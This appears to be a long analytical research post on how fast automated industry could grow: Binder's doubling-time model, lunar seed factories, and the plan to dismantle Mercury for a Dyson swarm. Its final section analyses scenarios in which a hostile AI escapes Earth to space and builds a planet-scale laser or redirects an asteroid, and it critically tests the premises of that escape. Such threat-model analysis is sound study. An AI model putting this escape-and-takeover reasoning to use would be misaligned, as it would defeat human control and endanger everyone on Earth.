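Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the last two columns, which gives roughly one year before consumption.

The robots in the table cost $30,000 each, which a robot replacing $30-an-hour labor around the clock would earn back in six weeks. If robots and their computing cost ten times as much, the doubling time in the middle column rises from 11 months to 18. In the later article, Binder writes that a tenfold increase would not significantly affect growth, which understates the effect found in the series.

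Poorer ore matters much less. Even if mining copper, nickel, lead and zinc took 20 times as much equipment, the growth rate would fall by only about 5%. Oil is a bigger problem, since building an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil.

Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels and batteries lengthens the doubling time from 11 months to about 18, not counting construction delays. That estimate includes only four hours of storage, which Binder agrees is too little for reliable power. The table's allowance for mining and fuel adds less to the doubling time than a full switch to solar would, so an economy that stopped burning fossil fuels would probably take closer to two years to double.

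Construction delays slow growth because materials in an unfinished factory produce nothing. If buildings take an average of two years to become useful, the doubling time rises from 11 months to 17. Binder uses six months, on the grounds that Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days and that materials wait, on average, for only half the construction period.

Today's economy would also need time to reach the right mix. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, machinery and metal production double within months, but energy takes about four years to double and roughly two more to double again. The third part instead examines faster methods that industry has already used. An economy without human workers doesn't need offices, payroll departments or driver's cabs. It can also return to older methods that used more labor and less machinery, such as those of a 1947 steel mill. With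 these changes, Binder's central estimate of the doubling time is four to eight months.

### Energy payback time as a ceiling

Energy payback time is the time a power source needs to produce the energy that went into making it. For an economy that spends all its power on new panels,

shortest doubling time = 0.69 × energy payback time

An energy payback time of ten days for solar panels would allow doubling in about a week. Cheap labor cannot lower this limit unless it also reduces the energy needed to make the panels.

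Present-day power sources have a payback time of around a year. In Binder's model of a solar-powered economy, electricity has the longest payback time of any industry, at 1.6 years, and the whole economy needs at least 17 months to double. If energy were free, the economy could double in about five and a half months, and industries such as steel and machine tools would then limit its growth.

Most of the material in an ordinary solar panel helps it survive decades outdoors. An economy that doubles every few months gains little from that durability, so Binder designed a panel to last one year. It is a plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square meter, which robots would unroll on the ground and fasten with steel staples. Making a square meter takes about 4 megajoules. At a sunny site, the film averages 40 watts per square meter over day and night, so it generates the energy used to make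 it in little more than a day.

Adding cables, converters, batteries and a 1,000-kilometer transmission line raises the payback time to about ten days. After also counting the factories that make this equipment and the time to build them, Binder estimates that the energy system could double in about 16 days. Other versions of the design, with up to twelve days of delay at each link in the supply chain, could double in ten days to a month.

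The film needs two stacked layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light even when very thin, and nobody makes such cells on a large scale yet. The batteries store energy by turning iron ore into iron. One of their catalysts would have to last a year, but researchers have demonstrated it only for hundreds of hours. Binder used the AI model Claude Opus 4.8 to estimate how light each factory could be. Most of the estimates are at most six times better than present industry, but the one for the delivery fleet is 19 times better.

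Known reserves of iodine and cesium would run out at around 100 terawatts, five or six times the world's present power use, although seawater contains more iodine and other designs might avoid cesium. The calculation is good evidence that energy alone doesn't prevent doubling within weeks. We can infer little from it about vehicles, robots and chips, which have longer supply chains and which Binder thinks could be slower.

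### Three stages and several objections

Davidson and Hadshar estimated a similar starting speed in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note. In the first stage they describe, AI directs human workers through phones and sensors, which might raise physical output about tenfold. Next, robots replace the workers, and factories begin to build more factories. The last stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build things atom by atom.

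For the robot stage, Davidson and Hadshar compare the value that American manufacturing adds in a year with the value of its equipment. This gives a doubling time of about two years, which they shorten to a year or less because automated factories could run at night and be better managed. Binder helped suggest this method to them, so the agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it looks. Elsewhere in the note, they put the initial doubling time at "a few years".

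They expect growth to speed up as manufacturers gain experience, until doublings take days or weeks, partly because fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. But flies and rats eat food that other organisms have already made, and they don't build power plants. Another calculation assumes that costs keep falling with experience as the number of robots grows a billionfold. Its results range from a few days to less than a second, so it is hard to take any of them as a forecast.

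Both studies assume that machines can do every job in the supply chain. Binder acknowledges this, and argues that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, examine nine objections to very fast growth, including regulation, production bottlenecks and the pace of automation. Input-output tables can help assess the bottlenecks, but not what governments will permit or when robots will be good enough.

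Binder replies that a few tasks machines can't do would not matter much at first. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers from the other 19 could move to it, and output could grow 20-fold before labor ran short. That works only if those workers can do the remaining task, and most of them couldn't repair chip-making machines, for example. In economic models where every task is essential, a single slow task limits total output however cheap the others become.

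Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, objects that Binder's work shows such growth is possible but does very little to establish how likely it is. This seems right, because the equation finds the best mix of industries for growth, and real owners might choose another. Binder also makes a separate, political argument that competition would push countries to reinvest, since those that held back would fall behind. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows 12 indicators of explosive growth and finds no decisive evidence of it so far. We would expect the same result even if Binder were right, because full automation hasn't happened.

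### The same calculation off Earth

The same equation applies on the Moon, but A, B and D would all be different. The main improvement is sunlight. As with orbital data centers, a panel in constant light yields three to five times as much energy as one at a sunny site on Earth. A panel lying flat at the Moon's equator receives only about twice as much sunlight as one lying flat at a sunny site on Earth.

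A silicon panel that takes a year on Earth to generate the energy used to make it would take two and a half to four months in constant sunlight, if making it took no more energy. The shortest possible doubling time would then fall to between two and three months. The whole economy would benefit less, because even free energy would only cut the doubling time of Binder's solar-powered economy from 17 months to five and a half, so more sunlight can speed up growth about threefold at most.

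Binder's plastic film would be a poor choice for the Moon because lunar soil contains so little carbon. Supplying the roughly 63 grams of carbon in each square meter of film would take over 600 kilograms of soil. Enough film for the 1,700 kilowatts planned for the 1980 seed would require about 3,100 tonnes of soil, most of what its mining robots could dig in a year. Lunar cells need glass covers anyway. Glass is heavier than plastic, but the soil can supply plenty of it.

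An owner could instead launch panels from Earth. Forethought puts the propellant for one Starship launch at 4,500 tonnes, of which roughly 1,000 tonnes would be methane. With a 150-tonne payload, the methane provides more than 90 kilowatt-hours of energy per kilogram delivered to orbit. A Starlink-type array would need a little over two months to produce as much energy as its launch used. The array could power chips in orbit, but it couldn't supply energy to smelt metal on Earth for the next rocket.

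Almost every other condition is worse on the Moon than on Earth. The Moon has no air for burning fuel or cooling machines, no rivers to supply factories, and no existing industry. Binder estimates that if investors put 0.1% of American output, about $30 billion a year, into automated factories on Earth, those factories would match the output of the whole present economy in about twelve years. These factories could buy steel, trucks and electricity from the first day, while a seed factory on the Moon could buy only what arrives by rocket.

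A 100-tonne seed is also too small for this calculation, which assumes that half a steel mill makes half as much steel. That assumption is reasonable for a national economy, but not for a seed that weighs less than a single advanced lithography machine. Dividing the seed equally among the 398 industries in Binder's tables would leave about 250 kilograms for each, though a lunar economy could do without many of them.

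Lunar equipment may also produce less for its weight. Binder's one-year aluminum smelter weighs about 200 tonnes with its foundation and makes 810 tonnes of metal a year, about four times its mass. The ROXY pilot plant, designed to extract oxygen and metal from lunar soil, would make about its own mass in a year. This comparison somewhat understates ROXY's relative performance, because ROXY includes digging robots and starts from raw soil, while the smelter starts from refined aluminum oxide.

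As a rough guide, doubling time rises in proportion to the equipment needed per unit of output. An economy that doubles in 18 months on solar power would take about three years if it needed twice as much equipment, and six if it needed four times as much. Wear would lengthen the doubling time further, while stronger sunlight would offset part of the increase. No one has enough data to fill in an input-output table for the Moon, but early lunar industry seems more likely to double in several years than in several months.

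### What more intelligence could change

Better AI would help most with design and control, and designing a factory with fewer kinds of parts would also raise its closure. In Binder's third installment, known methods cut the doubling time from about a year to between four and eight months, which suggests what better design alone might achieve.

An engineer who commented on that installment of *The AI Industrial Explosion* proposed making everything smaller. Many types of machine work about five times as fast when every dimension is cut to a fifth, and the engineer roughly estimated that an economy of such machines would double in about five weeks. Smaller machines would suit a seed because each would weigh 1/125 as much. But the engineer noted that ovens and electric motors don't follow this rule, and a lunar factory depends heavily on both. A small furnace also loses heat faster for its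 size.

Closure depends only partly on design, because no design can supply elements that the soil lacks. Experiments also take time. An AI might predict which catalyst will last a year, but it would still need a long test to be sure.

Travel time is harder to reduce. Binder gives a simple formula for an economy in which new equipment has to wait before it starts to work:

g = k × e^(−g × L)

Here k is the growth rate without delay and L is the delay in years. The table applies the formula to two factories whose new machines must all travel before they start work.

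| Delay | Doubles in 12 months without delay | Doubles in 1 month without delay |
|---|---|---|
| 4 days, as for a flight to the Moon | 12.1 months | 1.1 months |
| 6 months | 16 months | 3.4 months |
| 1 year | 19 months | 5.1 months |
| 2 years | 24 months | 8 months |

With a two-year journey, a factory that is twelve times as fast grows only three times as fast. Better technology therefore speeds up growth much less when machines have to spread over long distances. Travel time slows growth less if each site makes most of its own equipment and orders lightweight imports in advance. AI can help with that planning. Better engines could shorten some journeys but would use more energy.

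Chemistry sets a minimum for the energy needed to make a kilogram of metal. Making aluminum from natural materials takes at least 8 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, while the ROXY design uses 39 for its mixed metal, so perhaps a fivefold improvement is possible. The best iron and aluminum plants on Earth are within about a factor of two of their minimum, and decades of engineering have brought them only slightly closer to it.

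A factory in space also has to radiate away its waste heat. A furnace releasing heat at 600°C needs a radiator about one forty-seventh the size that chips would need to release the same amount at 60°C. Better designs could therefore use smaller radiators by running machines hotter, and more efficient chips would produce less heat per calculation. But a factory that uses twice as much power at the same temperature still needs twice the radiator area.

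### How much room Earth has left

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates that solar power on Earth could raise the economy's energy supply about 3,000-fold, and that solar power in space could raise it another billionfold. The figure for Earth seems high if the starting point is the world's present use of 18 terawatts, because it would then require over a quarter of the sunlight that reaches the top of the atmosphere. Covering all the land on Earth with Binder's film would supply about 6,000 terawatts, a 330-fold increase.

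The two estimates are fairly close when measured in doublings. A 3,000-fold increase takes less than 12 doublings, and a 330-fold increase takes a little over eight. Covering only 5% of the land would allow about four doublings. At one doubling a year, growth on Earth could continue for little more than a decade, even under the highest estimate.

80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* identifies waste heat as the hardest limit to engineer around. Nuclear power, for example, adds heat that Earth would not otherwise receive. If industry released heat equal to 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs, which is almost 70 times present energy use, the planet would warm by about 0.6°C before feedbacks such as extra water vapor increased the effect. Solar power adds less heat, because the ground would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway.

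Until growth approaches these limits, an owner has little reason to hurry into space. Suppose industry on Earth doubles every year for ten years and rocket production keeps pace. Launching a 100,000-tonne seed would then be as easy as launching a 100-tonne seed is today. A 100-tonne seed launched at the start would have to double every year, without suppliers, to reach about the same size by then.

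An early seed would also take a long time to catch up with Earth's industry. A 100-tonne seed needs about 25 doublings to match a year's output of present human industry. If the seed doubled as fast as Earth's industry, it would catch up only after Earth had run out of room, 34 to 37 years after the seed started. If it doubled twice as fast, it would still need 17 or 18 years.

Cheap robot labor could also weaken the case for orbital data centers. In a comment on Forethought's study, a co-author conceded that orbit might offer little advantage if robots made data centers on Earth very cheap to run. A fast-growing economy might burn its remaining oil and gas first, or build in deserts and at sea.

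Computing could still move to space before heavy industry does. 80,000 Hours notes that there is little need for chips to be on Earth. A data center in orbit can send its output, such as a drug design, to Earth by radio, but steel made in orbit would have to be shipped down.

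## Taking Mercury apart to build a swarm of solar collectors

In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed that a civilization could surround its star and use all of its light. He first wrote of a "spherical shell", which would be very unstable if it were solid. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) recounts that he explained in a reply to critics that he meant a swarm of separate collectors in orbit. Dyson wanted to build the swarm from a planet the size of Jupiter, and estimated that taking the planet apart would require as much energy as the Sun puts out in 800 years. *IRAS-based whole-sky upper limit on Dyson Spheres* (2008) points out that this plan has a bootstrap problem, because the Sun's entire output isn't available until the collectors are in place.

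*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) proposes dismantling Mercury instead of Jupiter and using energy from the first collectors to build the rest. People who claim that a Dyson swarm could be finished within decades usually rely on this paper.

### The cycle

Mercury is small, consists mostly of metal, and receives over six times as much sunlight per square meter as Earth. The plan starts with solar panels on its surface that power mines and mass drivers. The mass drivers launch the mined material to factories in space, which turn it into solar collectors. These orbit the Sun at about Mercury's distance and beam power back to the planet, which speeds up the mining.

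| Quantity | Armstrong and Sandberg's figure |
|---|---|
| Seed | 1 km² of solar panels |
| Sunlight that arrives at Mercury as useful power | 1/3 |
| Share of that power used for lifting | 1/10 |
| Time to turn material into working collectors | 5 years |
| Share of the planet suitable for collectors | 1/2 |
| Time to take the whole planet apart | 31 years and 85 days |

Most of the mass leaves Mercury in the last four years of launches. The last collectors start operating five years after the final launch, so the swarm is complete after about 36 years. Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun, would amount to 3.92 kilograms per square meter, equivalent to a sheet of iron half a millimeter thick.

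The five years are a delay, although in a comment on *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, the post's writer calls them "essentially the doubling time" and considers them extremely conservative. The first square kilometer delivers about three gigawatts, and a tenth of that power can lift 33 kilograms of material a second. In five years, that is enough for about 670 square kilometers of collectors. Growing from one square kilometer to a complete sphere takes about 55 doublings, which would last 276 years at five years each. To finish in 36 years, the swarm has to double every eight months.

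### The Sun supplies enough energy

Mercury's gravitational binding energy, the energy needed to pull all its material apart against gravity, is 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. The Sun emits that much in about 78 minutes. A finished swarm would need about 39 hours to supply it, since only one-thirtieth of the collected sunlight goes into lifting material.

The writer George Dvorsky had brought the plan to the press, and critics in 2012 got very different figures for how long the collectors would take to recover the energy the project used. Vice's *forget wimpy plans and nimbys* quotes the astronomer Phil Plait asking that question. The Forbes writer Alex Knapp calculated 120 trillion years for the earliest stage, and Popular Science's *Why Turning Mercury Into a Dyson Sphere* gives 174 years for the complete swarm.

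The first figure is reasonable for a seed that never grows, but the plan depends on growth. The second is wrong by a factor of about a million. *why we won’t build a dyson sphere soon* (2012) applies it to a perfectly efficient shell, which would need less than an hour and a half. Knapp may have confused square meters with square kilometers, which differ by a factor of a million.

The plan also allows enough energy for refining. If lifting a kilogram of material takes nine megajoules, and this uses a tenth of the power, 81 megajoules remain for each kilogram lifted. Half of the material becomes collectors, so about 45 kilowatt-hours are available per kilogram of collector. The ROXY plant's design needs 39 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of mixed metal. *3 stages* objects that the model doesn't account for refining and infrastructure. The objection is fair for infrastructure, since the model gives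 no mass to mines, refineries or mass drivers, but the model does set aside energy for refining.

### Heat is a harder problem

Armstrong and Sandberg mention that cooling the planet's core could be difficult, but they don't calculate how the surface would get rid of heat. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, a blog post, calculates that if the Sun's whole output ended up as heat on Mercury, the surface would have to reach 97,000 K to radiate it away. Iron and silicate rock boil at around 3,000 K at most, and the most heat-resistant material known melts at around 4,000 K. The post concludes that the project would reach its maximum heat after about two decades and take decades to millennia longer than 31 years.

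The time needed to radiate the heat is

t = q × E / (σ × A × T⁴)

Here E is the binding energy, q is the heat left behind per joule of lifting, A is Mercury's surface area of 7.5 × 10¹³ square meters, and σ and T have the same meaning as in the radiator equation for orbital data centers. The results below are new calculations, not Armstrong and Sandberg's. The first row assumes that launchers waste as much energy as they put into lifting (q = 1) and that the surface stays at 1,000 K. The other rows keep these assumptions except where noted.

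| Change | Time to radiate the heat |
|---|---|
| None | 13,000 years |
| Surface at 2,000 K, where much of the rock melts | 840 years |
| Surface at 4,000 K | 53 years |
| Heat equal to 10% of the lifting energy | 1,300 years |
| Heat equal to 1% of the lifting energy | 130 years |
| Radiators with 100 times the planet's surface area | 130 years |
| Only a tenth of the planet used | 2,200 years |
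| Only a hundredth used | 220 years |
| Only a thousandth used | 22 years |
| A hundredth used, heat equal to 10% of the lifting energy | 22 years |

Mercury's surface area also shrinks as material leaves, which would raise the first figure to about 22,000 years. Refineries on the surface could increase the heat up to tenfold, so they should be in orbit, as Armstrong and Sandberg propose.

The paper's schedule puts nearly all the lifting in the last four years. To keep to that schedule at 1,000 K, launchers and power receivers together could waste only about 0.03% of the lifting energy. Armstrong and Sandberg note that superconducting launchers could in theory be almost perfectly efficient, but they assume only 50% efficiency for launching their interstellar probes.

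Radiators would help less than the table suggests. Radiators placed close together mostly heat one another. To emit a hundred times as much heat as the bare planet, they would have to spread over a sphere ten times Mercury's radius, with coolant flowing up to 22,000 kilometers above the ground. Storing the heat underground wouldn't work. An amount equal to the lifting energy would warm the whole planet by about 11,000 K, and heat travels only about 25 meters into rock in a decade.

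Sending the heat away with the cargo may be a better solution. Heating a kilogram of rock by 1,000 K stores about half a megajoule, while lifting it takes 5.5 megajoules on average over the whole disassembly. If the launchers lose less than about 9% of the lifting energy as heat, the cargo could carry all of that heat away and cool down in space. But the launchers would have to handle red-hot cargo, and nobody has designed one that can.

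Using less of the planet is simpler. Armstrong and Sandberg think the most likely collector is a film about a thousandth of a millimeter thick, supported by struts. Not counting the struts, a complete sphere of iron film would take 0.1% of Mercury's mass. If half the mined material were suitable, the project would have to mine 0.2% of the planet, and radiating the heat at 1,000 K would take about 45 years.

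One online critic raised a more basic objection, that concentrated sunlight cannot be brighter than the Sun's surface. This limit applies to mirrors and lenses, and would cap the power they could focus on Mercury at about one 80,000th of the Sun's output. But the planned collectors turn sunlight into electricity, transmit the power as beams, and shed their waste heat where they are. One of the paper's two authors gave this answer, adding that waste heat was by no means trivial, and now prefers much lighter foil collectors, for which the largest asteroids would supply enough material.

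Even without any of these solutions, heat would not cap the launch rate until after about 34 of the 55 doublings, assuming q = 1 and a surface at 1,000 K. By then the swarm would catch only 0.00003% of the Sun's light, but it would deliver over two million times as much power as humanity uses. Heat could therefore delay a complete swarm for thousands of years without preventing its owner from becoming enormously powerful.

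### The assumption behind the 31 years

Armstrong and Sandberg consider their exact figures fairly unimportant, as long as each round of collectors can supply the energy to build a larger one. They are right about most of the figures, because exponential growth makes up for a smaller seed or a less efficient launcher within a few doublings. But this cycle works only if the industry can make every part of itself, and if making a collector takes five years whether the industry is building a thousand or a trillion.

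The paper offers little support for the first condition. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that people can automate any task they can perform, including building new factories. They cite the 1980 NASA design, which had no parts list, and expect future generations to do better.

A Dyson swarm also needs closure much nearer to 100% than a lunar factory does. If each square kilometer of collector carried one imported chip weighing a gram, the complete swarm would need 42 billion tonnes of chips. Imports would also be slow to arrive. NASA's MESSENGER probe took more than six and a half years to reach orbit around Mercury, though it followed an unusually slow route to save fuel.

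The seed is also larger than it looks. At the paper's figure for weight per square meter, the first square kilometer of panels would weigh about 3,900 tonnes. Those panels would power the launch of roughly a million tonnes of material a year. The 1980 factory needed 100 tonnes of machinery to process 4,000 tonnes of soil, and at that ratio the mines and refineries would weigh about 26,000 tonnes.

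The next table tests the second condition. Its first three rows apply Binder's formula for growth with a delay, and the last two use the doubling times that seemed plausible for early lunar industry. The formula gives 39 years in the first row, close to the 36 years implied by Armstrong and Sandberg's simulation.

| Assumption | Doubling time | Matches humanity's present power use | Complete swarm |
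|---|---|---|---|
| The paper's figures | 8 months | 9 years | 39 years |
| Each collector takes ten times as much energy | 13 months | 14 years | 62 years |
| Collectors take 20 years to make | 27 months | 29 years | 126 years |
| Twice as much equipment as on Earth | 3 years | 38 years | 166 years |
| Four times as much equipment | 6 years | 75 years | 331 years |

Under the paper's assumptions, a collector takes less than three days to generate the energy used to make it, so a tenfold increase in the energy required adds only 23 years to the project. Building the mines and launchers would also take energy and lengthen the time needed to recover it, as cables and batteries did for Binder's solar film.

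Faster construction greatly shortens the schedule. If collectors took one year to make instead of five, the formula gives a complete swarm in about 11 years, as long as everything else could keep up. In the discussion of *3 stages*, one commenter suggests that an industry that starts at a million tonnes and doubles every month could take Mercury apart in about four years. The commenter acknowledges that this estimate ignores heat. It also requires a nearly closed industry, including everything from furnaces to chips, to copy itself in a month, and nobody has shown with a real design that this is possible.

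### Keeping the swarm in one piece

A finished swarm needs constant steering. *Ground to Dust* (2025) calculates that the collectors in a full swarm would destroy one another within about a year if they followed random orbits. *Dust to Dust* (2026) concludes that such a swarm would self-destruct immediately if nobody controlled it.

Armstrong and Sandberg expected the need for coordination and argued that collectors have plenty of energy for small course corrections. This seems right for working collectors, but broken ones cannot steer, so a swarm would need some way to remove them quickly. A sparser swarm would have much more time to do this, since collectors covering 1% of the sky around the Sun would collide about a hundredth as often.

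A complete swarm at Mercury's distance would also block Earth's sunlight. Most of the energy would still reach Earth, but as infrared waste heat, which plants cannot use. *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* (Peters, 2025) concludes that life on Earth could survive only if the sphere were larger than Earth's orbit.

That conclusion is too strong for a swarm whose owner wants to protect Earth. Every orbit around the Sun crosses the plane of Earth's orbit, so the swarm can't leave a permanent gap there, but the collectors could turn edge-on while they pass between Earth and the Sun. Only about 0.001% of the sphere is in the way at any moment, so little power would be lost. The waste heat of all the other collectors would still warm Earth.

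### Later estimates

*3 stages* estimates that building a complete swarm from asteroids would take 20 to 60 years. The writer reconstructed Armstrong and Sandberg's model and varied the construction time, the refining costs and the distance from the Sun, but has not published the results, partly because of concern that they could be dangerous. The post describes the 20-to-60-year range as a subjective opinion, so the estimate provides little independent support for the 2013 paper.

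Asteroids would largely avoid the heat problem, because their material is spread over many small bodies with weak gravity. The whole asteroid belt has less than 1% of Mercury's mass, but that is still about seven times what a complete sphere of thin iron film would need. Sunlight in the belt is about 50 times weaker than at Mercury, so a collector of the original weight that stayed there would need about four months, instead of three days, to collect as much energy as it took to produce. The rate may also depend on a scarce ingredient, and *3 stages* suggests materials for onboard computers or argon for the thrusters.

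In the blog post *Likely not even a microDyson*, Sandberg credits the feedback loop to Robert Bradbury, who studied how to take planets apart. Sandberg estimates that the other rocky planets would take little longer to dismantle than Mercury, and that the gas giants would take a few centuries. These estimates come from the same model, so they have the same weaknesses.

*Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021) describes a much less ambitious plan, in which collectors would be built on Mars and launched by mass drivers. About fifty years after the first spacecraft left Earth, the collectors would supply as much power as humanity used in 2019, which the published version, *review and viability of a dyson swarm*, puts at 18.35 terawatts. Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm would pass that level in roughly a decade and eventually supply about seven trillion times as much.

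*Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021) takes a more doubtful view of automation. It proposes factories guided by astronauts, including on Mercury, and estimates that settling the solar system would cost $500 billion or more. It suggests that fully independent factories might come only in the very distant future, when a civilization already has a Dyson sphere, whereas Armstrong and Sandberg's plan requires such factories to build one.

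Peters calculated that a partial sphere of silicon solar cells, about twice as far from the Sun as Earth, would turn 4% of the Sun's output into electricity and warm Earth by less than 3 K. It would take 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon, about 40% of Mercury's mass. Mercury could not supply that much, because only about 30% of the planet is silicate rock, and most of that rock is not silicon. Collectors that use iron mirrors to focus light on small engines would avoid this shortage.

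### What the paper was for

Armstrong and Sandberg's paper starts from the Fermi paradox, as the University of Oxford's *Silence in the sky* explained in 2013. The paradox is the contrast between how likely intelligent life elsewhere seems and the lack of any sign of it. Armstrong and Sandberg wanted to show that a civilization able to travel between stars could also reach other galaxies. The "six hours" in the title are the time a finished swarm would need to collect the energy to launch probes to every galaxy within reach. If humans could do this, aliens in millions of galaxies have had time to reach us, which makes their absence more puzzling.

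The disassembly of Mercury takes up about two pages of the preprint. Readers who compared the versions report that the journal article cut the eight-page section on launching to one paragraph. Armstrong and Sandberg use exploratory engineering, the study of what known physics permits and future engineers could plausibly build. They assume that self-replicating machines and AI will become available "over the next few millennia", but do not predict when anyone will start taking Mercury apart.

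The heat problem hardly matters for the Fermi paradox, since even 22,000 years is very short compared with the billions of years aliens have had. But such a delay would be a serious problem for a scenario where someone completes a swarm within a few decades of building advanced AI.

The paper now often appears in that second context. Rational Animations, a video channel, turned it into a guide to taking over the universe "in three easy steps", starting with disassembling Mercury. *3 stages* uses it to argue that a small head start in space could decide who controls the solar system. Denain and Ho call it a striking example of exploratory engineering, but point out that such work usually lacks explicit assumptions about AI. They want researchers to ask how much sooner a technology would arrive with many AIs that match human experts or work a hundred times faster. For Mercury, the answer depends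 mainly on how much such AIs could shorten the five years it takes to make a collector, and on whether they could design an industry that needs nothing from Earth.

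## An AI that leaves Earth: escape and takeover scenarios

A hostile AI that fled Earth would also need an industry that imports nothing, and would need it as soon as it left. The forum post *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI*, which its writer calls a quick draft, describes such an escape. The scenario has several superintelligent AIs, some hostile and others built for defense. The defensive ones obey companies, governments or armies that have no plans to settle space. If a hostile one gets into space, it could use the resources there to build a laser with a beam wider than Earth, or steer an asteroid into the planet. The writer thinks defenders who stayed on Earth could neither stop such an attack nor recover from it.

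The post turns this into a "minimum viable defense theorem". If someone can use resources to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate the world, then defenders must hold enough resources to beat any weapon anyone could build with the rest. The writer sees this as a possible reason to pause AI development, or to place defensive AI with institutions that intend to expand into space.

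Written out in full, the escape argument has seven premises, and it needs all of them:

1. The AI gets computers and industrial machinery off Earth.
2. It has enough power there.
3. It can keep its equipment working without spare parts from Earth.
4. It has enough chips or can make them.
5. Its industry can make every other part of itself from local material.
6. The industry has time to grow before anyone on Earth can stop it.
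7. It can build a weapon that Earth can neither destroy nor survive.

### What could leave Earth

An AI that runs on orbital data centers already has computers in space and can send software to them by radio, but excavators and furnaces have to go by rocket. SpaceX set a record in 2025 with 165 orbital launches, according to Fortune (2026), but its Falcon rockets are far too small to land a 100-tonne seed on the Moon. Starship would need about ten launches to do it, each requiring thousands of tonnes of propellant, a launch tower and a ground crew.

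The easiest assumption to accept in these scenarios is that the AI would have enough power, because sunlight in space is strong and nearly constant. But solar cells wear out. Forethought expects the cheap silicon cells that Starlink uses to lose 8% of their output a year. The radiation-resistant cells on China's Gaofen-3 satellite lost only about 0.18% a year, but such cells cost at least a hundred times as much per watt.

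### A fleet that gets no supplies

Suppose an AI controls a fleet of orbital data centers and nothing else. Forethought derived a yearly loss of 9% from chip failures on Earth. At that rate, the share of chips still working after n years is 0.91ⁿ. The last column shows the fleet's computing power relative to Earth's, set to 100 at the start, if computing power on Earth doubles every two years.

| Years without supplies | Chips still working | Solar output left | Computing relative to Earth's |
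|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100 |
| 5 | 62% | 66% | 11 |
| 10 | 39% | 43% | 1.2 |
| 20 | 15% | 19% | 0.015 |

The fading of the solar panels makes little difference, because the chips fail slightly faster and fewer working chips need less power. Halving the chips' failure rate would leave 40% of them working after 20 years, but the fleet would still have fallen almost as far behind Earth.

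With 15% of its chips still working after 20 years, a fleet of a thousand satellites with 100 chips each would have about 15,000 working chips. By the rough estimate for the human brain used earlier, that equals the computing power of more than 50,000 people. But the satellites would have no machines to build anything with, including new chips.

The real decline would probably be steeper, because satellites in low orbit also need fuel to stay up, and Starlink's thrusters only have to last for a five-year mission.

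Satellites in higher orbits stay up longer, but radiation wears out their chips sooner. At 800 kilometers, Forethought expects a shielded chip to receive 1,000 to 2,000 rad a year. At that rate, the chip's memory could become unreliable within one to two years, judging by Google's beam test. Thicker shielding would help, but someone would have to install it before launch.

An AI with a factory on the Moon would be better off, since it could bury its computers and make some of its own parts. It would still need chips, and a stockpile would only delay the need to make its own. It would also have to do without the other imports, which every existing design for a lunar factory either includes or avoids only in theory. Nobody has yet made even a simple machine part on the Moon from lunar soil, so full closure, where the factory makes everything it needs, is the least supported premise in the argument.

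### How much industry the weapon needs

The larger the weapon, the longer the industry must grow before it can build it. Suppose the laser has to deliver as much power to Earth as sunlight does, which would raise the planet's average temperature by roughly 50°C before any feedbacks. If the collectors are as far from the Sun as Earth is, and a third of the sunlight falling on them ends up in the beam, they need three times the area of Earth's disk, or about 380 million square kilometers. This is about 40 times the area of the Moon's disk.

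The collectors would weigh about three billion tonnes if they were made of the thin iron film that Armstrong and Sandberg considered for a Dyson swarm, or 1.5 trillion tonnes at the heavier figure they used for Mercury. Neither estimate includes the lasers, supports or radiators.

| Doubling time | Thin film (25 doublings) | Heavier collectors (34 doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2 years | 3 years |
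| 1 year | 25 years | 34 years |
| 3 years | 75 years | 101 years |
| 6 years | 149 years | 203 years |

These times assume a 100-tonne seed. The last two rows use the doubling times that seemed plausible for early lunar industry. The table describes the weapon in the post, but a narrower beam would take less power and could still do terrible damage.

Redirecting an asteroid would also take a large industry. A rock ten kilometers across weighs about 1.3 trillion tonnes. Changing its speed by one meter per second would use about 65 million tonnes of propellant, even with engines that expel it at 20 kilometers per second. The change in speed the AI would need depends on the asteroid's orbit.

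The "minimum viable defense theorem" is persuasive if an attacker can turn unclaimed resources into a weapon before anyone responds. If industry in space takes decades to grow, defenders can attack it while it is still small, so they don't need to occupy the asteroid belt in advance. A mission that takes six months to arrive would find an industry with a three-year doubling time only 12% larger than at launch, while one that doubled every month would be 64 times larger. The argument therefore depends far more on the doubling time than on how much material space contains. It also assumes that defenders do not expand their own industry in the meantime, although Earth's economy could grow a thousandfold in ten years if it doubled every year.

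A commenter on the post objected that large structures in space are fragile. A cheap projectile from Earth might wreck a huge, thin laser, so Earth would have the advantage until the AI in space had far more energy. The writer tended to agree but replied that the AI could go further out and gather resources there.

Distance makes an attack from Earth harder, but it also slows growth. Sunlight is weaker in the asteroid belt, so each solar collector yields about a seventh of the power it would at Earth's distance from the Sun. The AI would also have to bring more equipment at the start, because the belt has nothing to salvage or buy.

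### Satellites are easy to find and break

An AI that stayed in Earth orbit would be within reach of existing weapons. Anyone can look up where its satellites are. For example, *Fuel as Identity* (2026), a study of laser links between satellites, uses public orbital data for all 11,109 Starlink satellites cataloged on October 26, 2026. Ground-based radars and telescopes can typically track objects as small as 10 centimeters. SpaceX's AI1 satellite would be 70 meters long, and its radiators would have to give off more than 100 kilowatts of infrared.

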